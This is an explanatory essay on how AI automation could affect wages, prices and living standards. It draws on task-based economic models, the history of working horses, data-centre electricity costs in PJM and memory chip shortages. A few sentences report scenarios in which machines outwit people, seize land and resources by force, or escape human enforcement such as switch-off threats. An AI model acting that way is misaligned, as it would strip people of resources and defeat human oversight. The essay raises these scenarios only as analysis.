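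Starting from 10²³, installed compute would have to grow about 5,000-fold, rather than 500,000-fold, for the limit to fall to 1%. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the limit would reach 1% in about nine years and 50% in about four. If a worker is worth 10¹⁸ operations a second, those times become 16 and 11 years. The thousandfold uncertainty about the brain therefore changes the date by only about seven years, and the hundredfold correction to installed compute changes it by about five.

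These dates for the limit matter only if AI can do every job by then. Growth in compute could also slow. Quarterly additions of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Companies now spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, and could not keep multiplying that without a dramatic change in the whole economy. Thompson and colleagues add that ordinary processors improved by 52% a year around the turn of the century but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, though the parallel chips that AI uses have kept improving for longer. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper for decades at many visual tasks that computers can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

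An economy that reinvests its output and doubles within a year or so, as Binder describes, could afford to keep building chips at roughly the recent pace. Without such an economy, compute might stay scarce for decades, and people would keep most of the income during that time.

### Wages that rise until they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, predict that wages collapse, a less reassuring result than Restrepo's guarantee about total wages. Their model divides work into many small tasks of differing complexity. People can do all of these tasks, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises over time. Producing output requires every task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

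Automation can push wages in either direction. When machines take over a task, the economy produces more, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But the people who used to do that task move into the remaining ones, which pushes wages down. With ten times as much capital as labour, a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital until about 91% of tasks are automated. After that, there are more people than the remaining tasks can use, so some have to compete with machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

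Wages can fall suddenly. In one example, where tasks are poor substitutes for one another, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of the tasks. Soon afterwards, wages drop by about 85%, reaching their lowest point while 9% of the tasks can still be done only by people. So rising wages during automation are poor evidence that wages will stay high once automation is complete.

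Korinek and Suh also simulate four possible futures:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
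| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some remain out of reach | Collapse, then begin to rise again around year nine |

In the last scenario, wages recover because investors eventually build enough machines to make workers scarce again in the tasks that only people can do. In the two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task, and wages stay down while the economy grows by 18% a year.

The values used in these simulations imply that wages fall by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5 after the collapse. A fall that large would ruin many households in a rich country, where most people could still afford food, and would leave most people in much of the world unable to afford it. The final wage equals what people would earn in this model if there were no machines. This is consistent with Restrepo's proof, which guarantees only that wages will not fall below that level.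 Output after full automation is also the same kind of sum in both models, with capital in this one taking the place of compute in Restrepo's. The two papers reach opposite-sounding conclusions mainly because one starts from an economy without AI and the other from something like today's.

Other assumptions change the outcome. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI speeds up research, wages can start growing again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter in reality but do not model them together.

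They also calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would start slowing automation after about 14 years, and wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost everything it could have produced. By then it would be far cheaper to let the machines work and give people money. The reason to protect jobs anyway would be that workers can strike, whereas people who live on payments depend on whoever pays them.

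### Work that only people can do

All the results so far that end with a tiny labour share assume that enough compute can replace anyone. Thompson and colleagues give athletes as a counterexample. People watch sport partly to see human beings struggle to win, and a faster machine would not provide that. For such work α is infinite, and the cost of compute puts no ceiling on pay. Athletes' pay would depend on how much the owners of compute wanted to spend on sport. If the owners always spent the same fraction of their growing wealth, athletes' pay would rise with the economy. But only a few people can make a living this way, and millions of former office workers might want to try.

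Wages could continue to grow after full automation became possible if society kept enough jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. But they think such jobs may not last. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, leaving verdicts to people would become hard to defend.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, looks for a lasting human advantage in physical work. Moravec's paradox is that perception and movement, which people find easy, take machines far more computing power than logic or arithmetic. If some essential physical task were impossible to automate, workers would keep a fixed share of income however much compute there was. That share would be half in a version of the model where physical work accounts for half of output. Assuming that such a task exists contradicts the premise of AGI, and Bara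 agrees that if the task is only very expensive to automate, the labour share still eventually falls to zero.

He illustrates the delay with an example in which machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The timing is wrong because the example assumes 10²² operations a year worldwide, while the same paper elsewhere gives that figure as operations per second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so after correcting the units, machines would take over physical work after about six years.

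Checking what AI has done is another kind of human work that could be scarce. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating a task falls with the price of compute, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds. Longer and riskier jobs are much harder to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect pay for any measurable work, however prestigious, to fall towards the cost of compute, while people who can vouch for AI's output and accept liability for it earn more.

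The need for human checkers may not protect many people for long, and Catalini and colleagues give several of the reasons. Experts learn to check work by first doing it as juniors, and companies are automating the junior jobs. The remaining experts train their replacements whenever they write down how they judge a result. A company may also find it profitable to skip the checking and let others bear the risk, or to have one AI check another, even though the two may share the same blind spots. Demand for human checkers would then depend on courts, insurers or regulators requiring them. And if AI did learn to check reliably, checking would become another kind of work with a finite α, and a checker would earn no more than the cost of the compute that could do the same work.

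## When machines and people need the same energy and land

Whether people can live on a wage capped by the cost of a machine depends on the price of food, heating and housing. Machines could raise those prices because they also need energy and land.

### Scarce chips and scarce energy

Only machines need chips, so when chips are scarce, machine work becomes expensive and people competing with it can charge more, while their groceries cost the same as before. Energy is different because people also need it to make fertiliser, run tractors, heat their homes and power the factories that make their clothes.

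Suppose a machine uses 5 kWh of energy and $20 of chip rental to do a person's daily work, and producing what the person needs for the day takes 50 kWh. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that energy is the whole cost of living.

| | Energy price per kWh | Chip rental per day | Highest daily wage | Daily cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips, cheap energy | $0.10 | $20 | $20.50 | $5 |
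| Cheap chips, cheap energy | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1 | $5 |
| Scarce chips, scarce energy | $1 | $20 | $25 | $50 |

In the first row, a person can earn about four times the cost of living. If chips become cheap, the most they can earn falls to a fifth of the cost of living, even though nothing they buy has gone up in price. If energy becomes ten times as expensive instead, the most they can earn rises by $4.50 a day, while the cost of living rises by $45 a day.

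More generally, if energy costs *p* dollars per kWh and a day's chips rent for *c* dollars, the wage can cover living costs only if

*c* + 5*p* ≥ 50*p*

so the chips must rent for at least 45 times the price of a kWh. The 45 is the difference between the energy the person needs and the energy the machine needs. If the machine needed more than the person, no rise in energy prices could push the wage below the cost of living. Matthew Barnett expects machines to need less. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he argues that even an AI running on hardware no more efficient than a brain would get more done with the same energy, because it would not get tired, lazy or distracted.

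Noah Smith's case for well-paid human work depends on chips staying scarce. In Noahpinion, he argues that they might, citing Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen that fast, so something other than energy must be making chips hard to produce. But a factory that costs twice as much may also produce far more computing power. If chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year, the $20 rental in the example will fall below the necessary $4.50 in under six years.

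Whether chips are scarce also depends on how much AI people want. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) compares two economies in which AI keeps getting more productive. In the first, better AI needs less from each chip and people want only a fixed amount of what it produces, so the chips' owners end up earning almost nothing, even though nobody has made more chips. In the second, chips put a hard limit on output and people want more than that, so the owners keep earning. A fixed number of chips would therefore protect wages only while people wanted more AI than those chips could supply.

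### Korinek's model of people and machines

"Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business. His slides *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) show what happens in his model of people and machines when both also need something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In the simplest version, output is

*Y* = *T*ᵅ × (*aH* + *bM*)¹⁻ᵅ

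where *T* is the amount of land, *H* and *M* are the numbers of people and machines, and *a* and *b* are their productivities. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to whoever owns the land.

For example, suppose 100 people live on 100 acres and α is one half. Each person has a productivity of 1 and needs one unit of output to live. Output is 100 units, exactly enough for everyone. Half of each person's income is a wage, and the other half is rent from an equal share of the land.

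In the same example, a machine also needs one unit of output but is 1.5 times as productive as a person. Adding it raises output by only 0.75 units, because it has to use land that people were already working. It uses more than it adds, so people would be better off without it. A machine four times as productive as a person adds about 2 units and uses one, which leaves more for people. In this example, a machine has to be more than twice as productive as a person to leave people with more. In Korinek's general rule, machines increase what people can have if the machines' productivity per unit of upkeep, multiplied by 1 − α, is higher than people's productivity per unit of upkeep.

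With machines four times as productive, these are three possible economies:

| | Output | Used by machines | Left for people | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, no machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 people, 75 machines | 200 | 75 | 125 | 0.25 |
| No people, 400 machines | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.125 if anyone applied |

The 100 people are best off with 75 machines, because any more would use more than they added. With 75, people are 25% richer on average, but their wages have halved. A person who owns no land earns a quarter of what they need to live.

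The second and third rows have the same land and technology, and differ only in who controls the land. Korinek says that in an economy like the one in the second row, either people own everything, including the machines, or the machines are free but own nothing, which he calls "emancipated but broke". Such an economy could drift towards the third row through ordinary trade if machines saved more patiently than people and earned higher returns. In a later version of the model, Korinek adds that machines might also outwit people or take resources by force.

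In the model, wages and the human population shrink towards zero as machines keep getting more productive, unless people keep all the rights to the land, machines have no use for the resources that human goods require, or machines need something that only people can make. AGI rules out the last exception. The second is hard to believe because machines need energy too, so people would have to rely on owning the land.

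The population could shrink without mass starvation. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019) that this could happen because more and more people decided they could not afford children. In a much harsher scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), landowners find that solar panels for machines pay better than crops, and most people die within a few years of the world giving up farming. The scenario describes how the third row might come about, but includes no evidence that landowners and governments would let it happen.

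### How soon resources could run short

Korinek's model starts with a resource that is already scarce. The economist Philip Trammell, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the pressure from such scarcity weak at present, because only a small share of income goes to the owners of natural resources. If doubling the world's machines and equipment also doubled output, wages would not have to fall. Cheap robots reliably reduce wages only if each extra robot leaves everyone with fewer resources to work with.

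People often ask who would hire them if a robot could do their job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell answers that a kilowatt-hour capable of so much would be very valuable, so power companies could charge a lot for it. This is less reassuring about household budgets than about wages, because in the example with scarce energy, a higher electricity price raised the wage a little and the cost of living a great deal. People would be safe only if power companies could build enough capacity to bring the price down again.

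Korinek and Stiglitz write that AI might remove one resource limit after another, much as the world has so far avoided running out of fossil fuels. They put human energy use at about 0.1% of what the Earth receives from the Sun, though the true figure is closer to 0.01%. Energy use could therefore grow ten-thousandfold, or double about 13 times, before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. This would take more than 450 years at 2% growth a year, or about 27 years if energy use doubled every two years, as it might in an economy like the one Binder describes. Crops would run short of sunlight well before that point. Growth beyond that level would need energy from space.

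Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI, but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress must slow at some point. Once it does, adding machines to the same land must eventually reduce the output of each one. This argument is hard to fault over 30,000 years, but it doesn't show when wages would start to fall. Barnett and Trammell agree on most of the economics and differ mainly on when resources will become scarce enough to matter.

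Early on, machines might hardly compete with people for resources. Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines to need mostly things that people have little use for, such as silicon, while people enjoy cheaper goods. But even then, if the owners of AI became much richer, they could outbid everyone else for homes near city centres, and workers would have to commute from further out.

Song finds that rising rents are not inevitable. Suppose robots halve the price of furniture. If people buy only 50% more, they spend less on furniture than before and have more money to bid for land, so rents rise. If they buy three times as much, they spend more on furniture, and rents fall. But Song's model assumes that making furniture uses no land. A data centre needs electricity whatever people do with their savings, so the result is more useful for understanding house prices than energy.

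### What happened to working horses

Machines have already taken over much of the work horses once did. In a passage quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, the economic historian Gregory Clark counts 3.25 million working horses in England at their peak in 1901. By then railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove factory machinery, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled wagons and canal boats. The internal combustion engine then replaced horses in much of that work, and by 1924 fewer than two million remained. Clark argues that all of the horses could have stayed employed at some wage, but that it would have been too low to pay for their feed.

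Horses remained in use longer on farms. Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* lists 1,089,418 horses used for farming in Great Britain in 1901 and 783,759 in 1931, a fall of 28%. The number of other horses in the census fell by almost two-thirds over the same period.

In the United States, the decline started later and went further. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a Department of Agriculture report, gives totals of almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. In the late 1910s, American farmers grew feed for these animals on about 92 million acres, a quarter of their cropland. By the late 1940s, they needed 30 million acres. Over the same period, the cropland that supplied Americans with food, fibre and tobacco grew from 215 million to 297 million acres. By 1956, slaughterhouses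 were taking about half of the horses and mules that left farms each year, mostly to make dog and cat food.

Engines replaced horses because they were cheaper to use, not because they made feed expensive. Smith notes that food was getting cheaper at the time, and attributes the horses' decline to the cost of city land for stables and of people's time to look after the animals. Csorba cites a study from the American South in which using a tractor instead of mules cut the cost of some operations by up to half. Horses therefore resemble the worker in the example whose wage collapsed when chips became cheap. Their replacement is weak evidence that machines would outbid people for food, but it shows that a cheap enough competitor can make a worker not worth feeding even when food is plentiful.

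The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok gives several reasons why people should do better than horses did. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he argues that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, which left horses nothing to specialise in. AI's lead over people varies far more from task to task. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appears as *what about the horses*, called the claim about engines obviously false and argued that engines replaced horses because manufacturers could produce them faster and more cheaply than anyone could breed horses.

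Csorba's figures show that horses did have something to specialise in. American farmers replaced them first on heavy machines that needed several animals, and kept them longest for light work. In 1956, farmers still used horses to pull the machinery on about 12% of the land sown with corn and cotton planters, but on only about 2% of the land sown with grain drills. But this specialisation gave horses very little to do, since two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals used them for fewer than ten days that year.

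Tabarrok's other reasons are stronger. Unlike a horse, a farmer can learn to drive a tractor, so new technology can make people more productive as well as replace them. People also own the machines and may spend the profits on things that other people make, whereas very little of the money saved by tractors went to anything a horse could provide.

Horses owned nothing and could not vote. When farmers no longer needed 62 million acres to feed horses, the gains went to the people who owned or rented the land and to those who ate what it grew. If the horses had owned those acres, they could have rented them out and lived on the income. The comparison fits best for people who own little besides their ability to work and whose government ignores them.

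### The Colorado River and famine in India

Smith thinks richer buyers have also sometimes taken resources away from people. His examples are farm companies that use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash crops that may have worsened a famine in late nineteenth-century India. In both cases, he writes, market forces sent local resources to rich people far away.

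The Colorado River is a poor example of what Smith describes. It shows almost the reverse, because old legal rights have kept water with people whom richer buyers could have outbid. Farms use most of the water that people take from the river, mainly because the law gives it to them. Western states generally give priority to whoever first put the water to use, and many farming districts established their claims before the cities grew. Farmers often pay very little for water that a city would pay more for. Under a 2003 deal, San Diego pays farmers in California's Imperial Valley to use less so that it can have the water they save.

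India fits his argument better. In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), the historian Mike Davis describes how merchants kept exporting grain during the famine of 1876–78, while the colonial government refused to interfere. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve even when there is food nearby, if their wages and property no longer buy enough of it. His main example is Bengal in 1943, where wartime spending around Calcutta pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers. About three million people died. Other scholars, including the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, think the harvest was worse than Sen allowed.

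Trade could also save lives. In a 2010 study of colonial India, Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that poor rains were much less likely to cause famine in districts that had a railway. Trains could carry grain into a hungry district or out of it, and people with no money depended heavily on government help. The Indians who starved in the 1870s had no vote they could use to make the government help them.

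### Limits, taxes and reserved resources

Smith expects most governments to act before AI prices people out of food, either by restricting AI's use of resources or by taxing its owners. In an introduction to the 2026 version of his post, he supports some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres can use, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

Such a limit would make energy work like chips. In the example with scarce energy, suppose the government reserved enough for people at $0.10 per kWh and let data centres compete for the rest at $1. A machine's daily work would still cost $25, but a person's needs would cost only $5. Society would give up whatever the machines could have produced with the reserved energy.

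Taxing land could help people without reducing output, because landowners cannot make less land in response. In the economy with 100 people and 75 machines, land earns 100 units of rent. If none of the people owned land, a 75% tax on the rent would raise the 75 units they would need on top of their wages. The machines would still be worth running. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such taxes could, in principle, leave everyone better off from automation. Energy is harder to tax this way, since a tax on power stations discourages companies from building them. A tax on the land under solar panels would avoid that problem.

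Korinek proposes three policies for the long run. Governments could pay everyone a subsistence income, reserve some property for humans, or steer technological progress so that it does people less harm.

A subsistence income has to keep up with prices. In the example, $5 a day covers all of a person's basic needs when energy costs $0.10 a unit, but only a tenth of them when it costs $1. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest regularly adjusting the payment to match the price of scarce resources.

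They call the second policy a human "reservation". People already own much of the world's land, and if they kept it, they could go on using it however expensive it became. Many would be tempted to sell, because AI systems could earn more from the land and would offer a high price. The law would have to forbid such sales, even when an owner wanted the money. People use up energy, unlike land, so they would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year.

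One way to steer progress would be to change the length of patents. Shorter patents would lower prices sooner and pass more of the gains from AI to the public, but they would also reduce innovation somewhat.

Someone has to enforce all of these policies. Korinek and Stiglitz think people might be able to enforce them against AI systems only somewhat more intelligent than humans, for instance by threatening to switch off the computers. They compare our chances against far more intelligent systems to those of a two-year-old trying to assert property rights over adults.

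## What data centres and chip demand cost other buyers today

Data centres already compete with households for electricity, and AI chips compete with phones for memory. Both cases show on a small scale what happens to other buyers when machines need something that people also need. But people own the companies buying the power and chips, and those companies sell mostly to people, so these cases are evidence only about competition for resources and cannot show how people would fare in an economy that had no use for them.

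### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh consumed worldwide that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's consumption that year.

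Data centres use a small but fast-growing share of the world's electricity. Their use rose by 17% in 2025, while total demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. They accounted for about a twelfth of that year's growth in demand. If their use kept doubling every five years, and total demand grew by about 3.7% a year, as the IEA forecasts for 2026 and 2027, data centres would reach half of the world's electricity use in the late 2050s.

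Better technology has not reduced AI's total energy use. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but the IEA points out that making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The agency also found no sign in share prices that AI would make energy more valuable in general, because AI's demand is too small compared with the whole energy sector. But investors increasingly linked AI with the value of some companies in gas turbines, electrical equipment and nuclear power.

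The effect is larger in the United States, where the IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023. The Electric Power Research Institute expects that share to reach 9 to 17% by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). The institute's demand estimates are about 60% higher than those it made two years earlier.

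*Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026), from the US government's Energy Information Administration, projects that servers will use 22 to 33% of commercial buildings' electricity by 2050, up from 7% in 2025, not counting the power that cools them. Total US electricity consumption will grow by 0.9 to 1.6% a year over that period, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). At the higher rate, consumption would double in 44 years, whereas electricity output doubles in about four years in Binder's model of an economy that puts everything into growth.

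Households are already paying more for electricity. The average price was 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and the November edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 18.2 cents for 2026 and 18.7 cents for 2027. Data centres are one of many things that affect this average, so the best evidence of their effect comes from a region where an independent auditor has tried to isolate it.

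### How new demand reaches a household bill

PJM runs the largest American power grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Power plants there earn money by selling electricity, and also by promising to be available when demand is highest. PJM buys these promises, called capacity, at an auction that it normally holds three years ahead. The cost reaches households in five steps:

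1. PJM forecasts the highest demand for the year in question, including demand from data centres that nobody has built yet, and adds a reserve.
2. The owners of power plants offer capacity, each at their own price.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and the last one it needs sets the price for every plant.
4. Companies that supply homes and businesses pay for this capacity.
5. They recover the money through their customers' bills.

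Because every plant receives the same price, a small amount of new demand can cost other customers a lot. Suppose households and businesses need 100 megawatts (MW), and existing plants offer exactly that much at $30 per MW a day. Then a new data centre needs another 3 MW, and the only plant that can supply it offers it at $300 per MW a day.

| Cost per day | Other customers pay | Data centre pays | Existing plants receive |
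|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $3,000 | – | $3,000 |
| Everyone in one auction | $30,000 | $900 | $30,000 |
| Data centre in a separate auction | $3,000 | $900 | $3,000 |

The data centre pays $900 either way, which is the full cost of the new plant. But if it buys in the same auction as everyone else, the other customers pay an extra $27,000 a day to the owners of existing plants. Requiring data centres to pay for the power they use would not prevent this.

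PJM's actual prices have risen about as steeply. Capacity cost $28.92 per MW a day for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM then agreed a price cap with the region's governors and federal regulators, and prices in the next three auctions were at or just below $330. The most recent auction, in July 2026, set a price of $325 for the year from June 2028, the highest the cap allowed.

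Data centres account for nearly all the recent growth in forecast demand. According to PJM (2025), the forecast peak rose by about 5,250 MW between the auctions for the years starting in 2026 and 2027, and data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of that. Monitoring Analytics is the independent company that checks PJM's markets for abuse and poor design. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) shows that forecasts included 7,927 MW of data-centre demand for the year from June 2025 and 21,470 MW for the year from June 2028.

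High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but few have come. The July auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to old ones, according to PJM (2026), and left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard, which allows for one shortage in ten years. PJM will have less in reserve if a plant fails on a very hot day, though this does not mean there will be blackouts.

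Lahvis and colleagues give several reasons for the slow response. Developers have trouble getting permits and sites, and worldwide demand for equipment has made gas plants much more expensive to build. The auction also guarantees a price for only one year, while a power plant takes many years to pay for itself. If the forecast data centres never arrived, the plant's owner could be left with a plant that nobody needed. Households therefore pay a high price without getting much extra supply.

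### How much of the increase comes from data centres

Monitoring Analytics estimates the data centres' effect by working out what each auction would have cost without them. It attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July auction to data centres, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions. Some of this is for data centres that do not exist yet. Customers whose suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts do not pay the auction price on all their power, so the total overstates what people will pay.

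The total cost of wholesale power, including capacity, electricity and transmission, averaged $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics estimates that it would have been $103.40 without the data centres' effect on capacity charges. The difference is about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that used 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 a month more if its supplier passed on the whole amount.

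Most of the increase since 2025 therefore came from something else. Electricity itself, as opposed to capacity, accounts for $23 of the $38 rise, and much of that was in January, when wholesale power averaged $191. These figures do not fully support the E&E News headline *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026), which is about the first three months of the year. But the monitor's estimate leaves out whatever data centres add to the price of electricity and transmission (Utility Dive, 2026), and Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, says data centres have raised both.

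Some analysts dispute that data centres are the main cause. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, blame PJM's auction design and its model of supply and demand. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The two explanations are compatible. In the example with three extra megawatts, the data centre causes the shortage, but the rule that pays every plant the same price raises the cost from $900 to $27,900.

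Whatever the cause, the average New Jersey electricity bill rose by 17 to 20% in 2025, according to Lahvis and colleagues. A factory that draws 10 MW paid about $6,000 a month for capacity in 2024 and will probably pay around $70,000 a month in 2028, according to an energy executive quoted by Utility Dive. The monitor estimates that the price cap saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two auctions that used it, Utility Dive reported.

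### When new demand lowers bills

A new data centre can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's cost is for power lines and plants, and stays the same however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has $600 million a year in these fixed costs and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it has to charge $60 per megawatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre buys another 2 million megawatt-hours and the utility can supply them with existing equipment, the charge falls to $50. If the utility needs new equipment costing $180 million a year, the charge rises to $65. Other customers are better off only if the new equipment costs less than $120 million a year, or $60 for each extra megawatt-hour.

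Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that American states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. In some of those states, prices fell after adjusting for inflation. But many grids had spare capacity in those years, and the study period ends before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025.

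The IEA likewise expects new demand to lower prices where supply is plentiful and raise them where it is tight. Data centres are useful customers because they draw power day and night, which keeps expensive equipment in use. But a developer can build one faster than a utility can build the plants and lines to serve it, and nobody knows in advance how much of its grid connection it will use.

So far, PJM seems to be the exception. Canary Media reported that data centres were not yet directly raising costs in most American regions, where volatile gas prices and the expense of repairing and expanding the grid have pushed up bills. Supply is also growing nationally. The EIA expects the country to add 72 gigawatts of solar capacity and 20 of wind in 2026 and 2027, and to close 13 gigawatts of coal plants. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so the new capacity will help supply data centres,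 which run day and night, less than these totals suggest.

### Memory chips, phones and computers

Only machines need AI processors, so a shortage of them can protect wages. Memory is different because phones, laptops and cars need it too.

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out very quickly. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of the world's HBM and most of its ordinary working memory, using the same kind of silicon wafer for both. According to Micron, HBM takes about three times as much wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory. If a manufacturer moves 10% of its ordinary-memory wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary memory falls by 10%, and it gains only about a third as much HBM as the ordinary memory it loses.

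Manufacturers made the switch because AI companies pay more. In December 2025, Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. Buyers of ordinary memory then had to compete for what was left. Phone makers cannot leave memory out of their phones, so they will pay much higher prices before they buy less.

In February 2026, the research firm Gartner forecast that the price of memory and storage would rise by 130% by the end of the year. It expected this to raise PC prices by 17% and phone prices by 13% from 2025 levels, and to cut PC sales by about 10% and phone sales by about 8%. IDC, another research firm, predicted a 13% fall in phone sales and warned that phones costing less than $100 might become permanently unprofitable to make. These forecasts date from early in the year, but they show that people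 who buy the cheapest phones lose most. Someone with $80 to spend may not be able to buy a phone at all, while someone who buys $1,000 phones can pay a little more or keep the old one for another year.

Supply is not catching up yet. HBM is also in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. New memory factories take years to build, and manufacturers remember earlier booms that ended with too many factories and collapsing prices. High profits usually bring more supply eventually, but ordinary memory could remain expensive if AI companies bought most of the new output too.

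### What investors and builders can stop

According to the IEA, five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and plan to spend 75% more in 2026, which would be about $700 billion. They now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Even these companies cannot pay for so many data centres from their own funds, so the pace of construction depends on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

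The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported. The Bank of England warned in November that this borrowing was adding to the risks in the global financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips.

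The cloud companies have to repay bondholders in cash, unlike the robot maker and the steelmaker that supply each other. Most of that cash has to come from people and businesses that pay to use AI. If too few of them pay, lenders will stop lending and the competition for power and memory will ease.

A large data centre can employ several thousand people during construction, many of them electricians, but only a few hundred once it is running. Skilled workers are hard to find on short notice, so electricians near the big projects can ask for higher pay, as Binder would expect in the early stages of an industrial boom. Most of them will have to find another project when the building is finished, but electricity prices stay high for everyone in the region for as long as supply is short.

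### Local refusals, utility rules and elections

People have also tried to limit data centres or make them pay more. Opponents have forced developers to cancel some major projects, and several states are considering new taxes, restrictions or a temporary ban, according to a report by the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS, cited by Utility Dive. Texas has paused new data-centre connections to its grid, the Arizona Daily Star reported in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for national limits.

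Refusing local approval for a data centre can lower electricity costs for people far from the site. PJM buys capacity for the data centres it expects, so fewer approvals should reduce its forecast and the auction price. In an August letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, asked PJM to prevent excessive prices at its next auction and mentioned the "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals". By November, other states' advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to postpone the December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (2026).

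Other rules let data centres connect but shift more of the cost to them. In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved terms requiring new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they say they will need, even if they use less. This protects other customers if a utility builds power lines for a data centre that never opens, but it does not shield them from a higher price at PJM's auction.

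Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, for the reason shown in the example with three extra megawatts. He wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction. In the example, a separate auction would bring other customers' costs back to $3,000 a day. The data centres' owners, rather than households, would also pay for any capacity that proved unnecessary.

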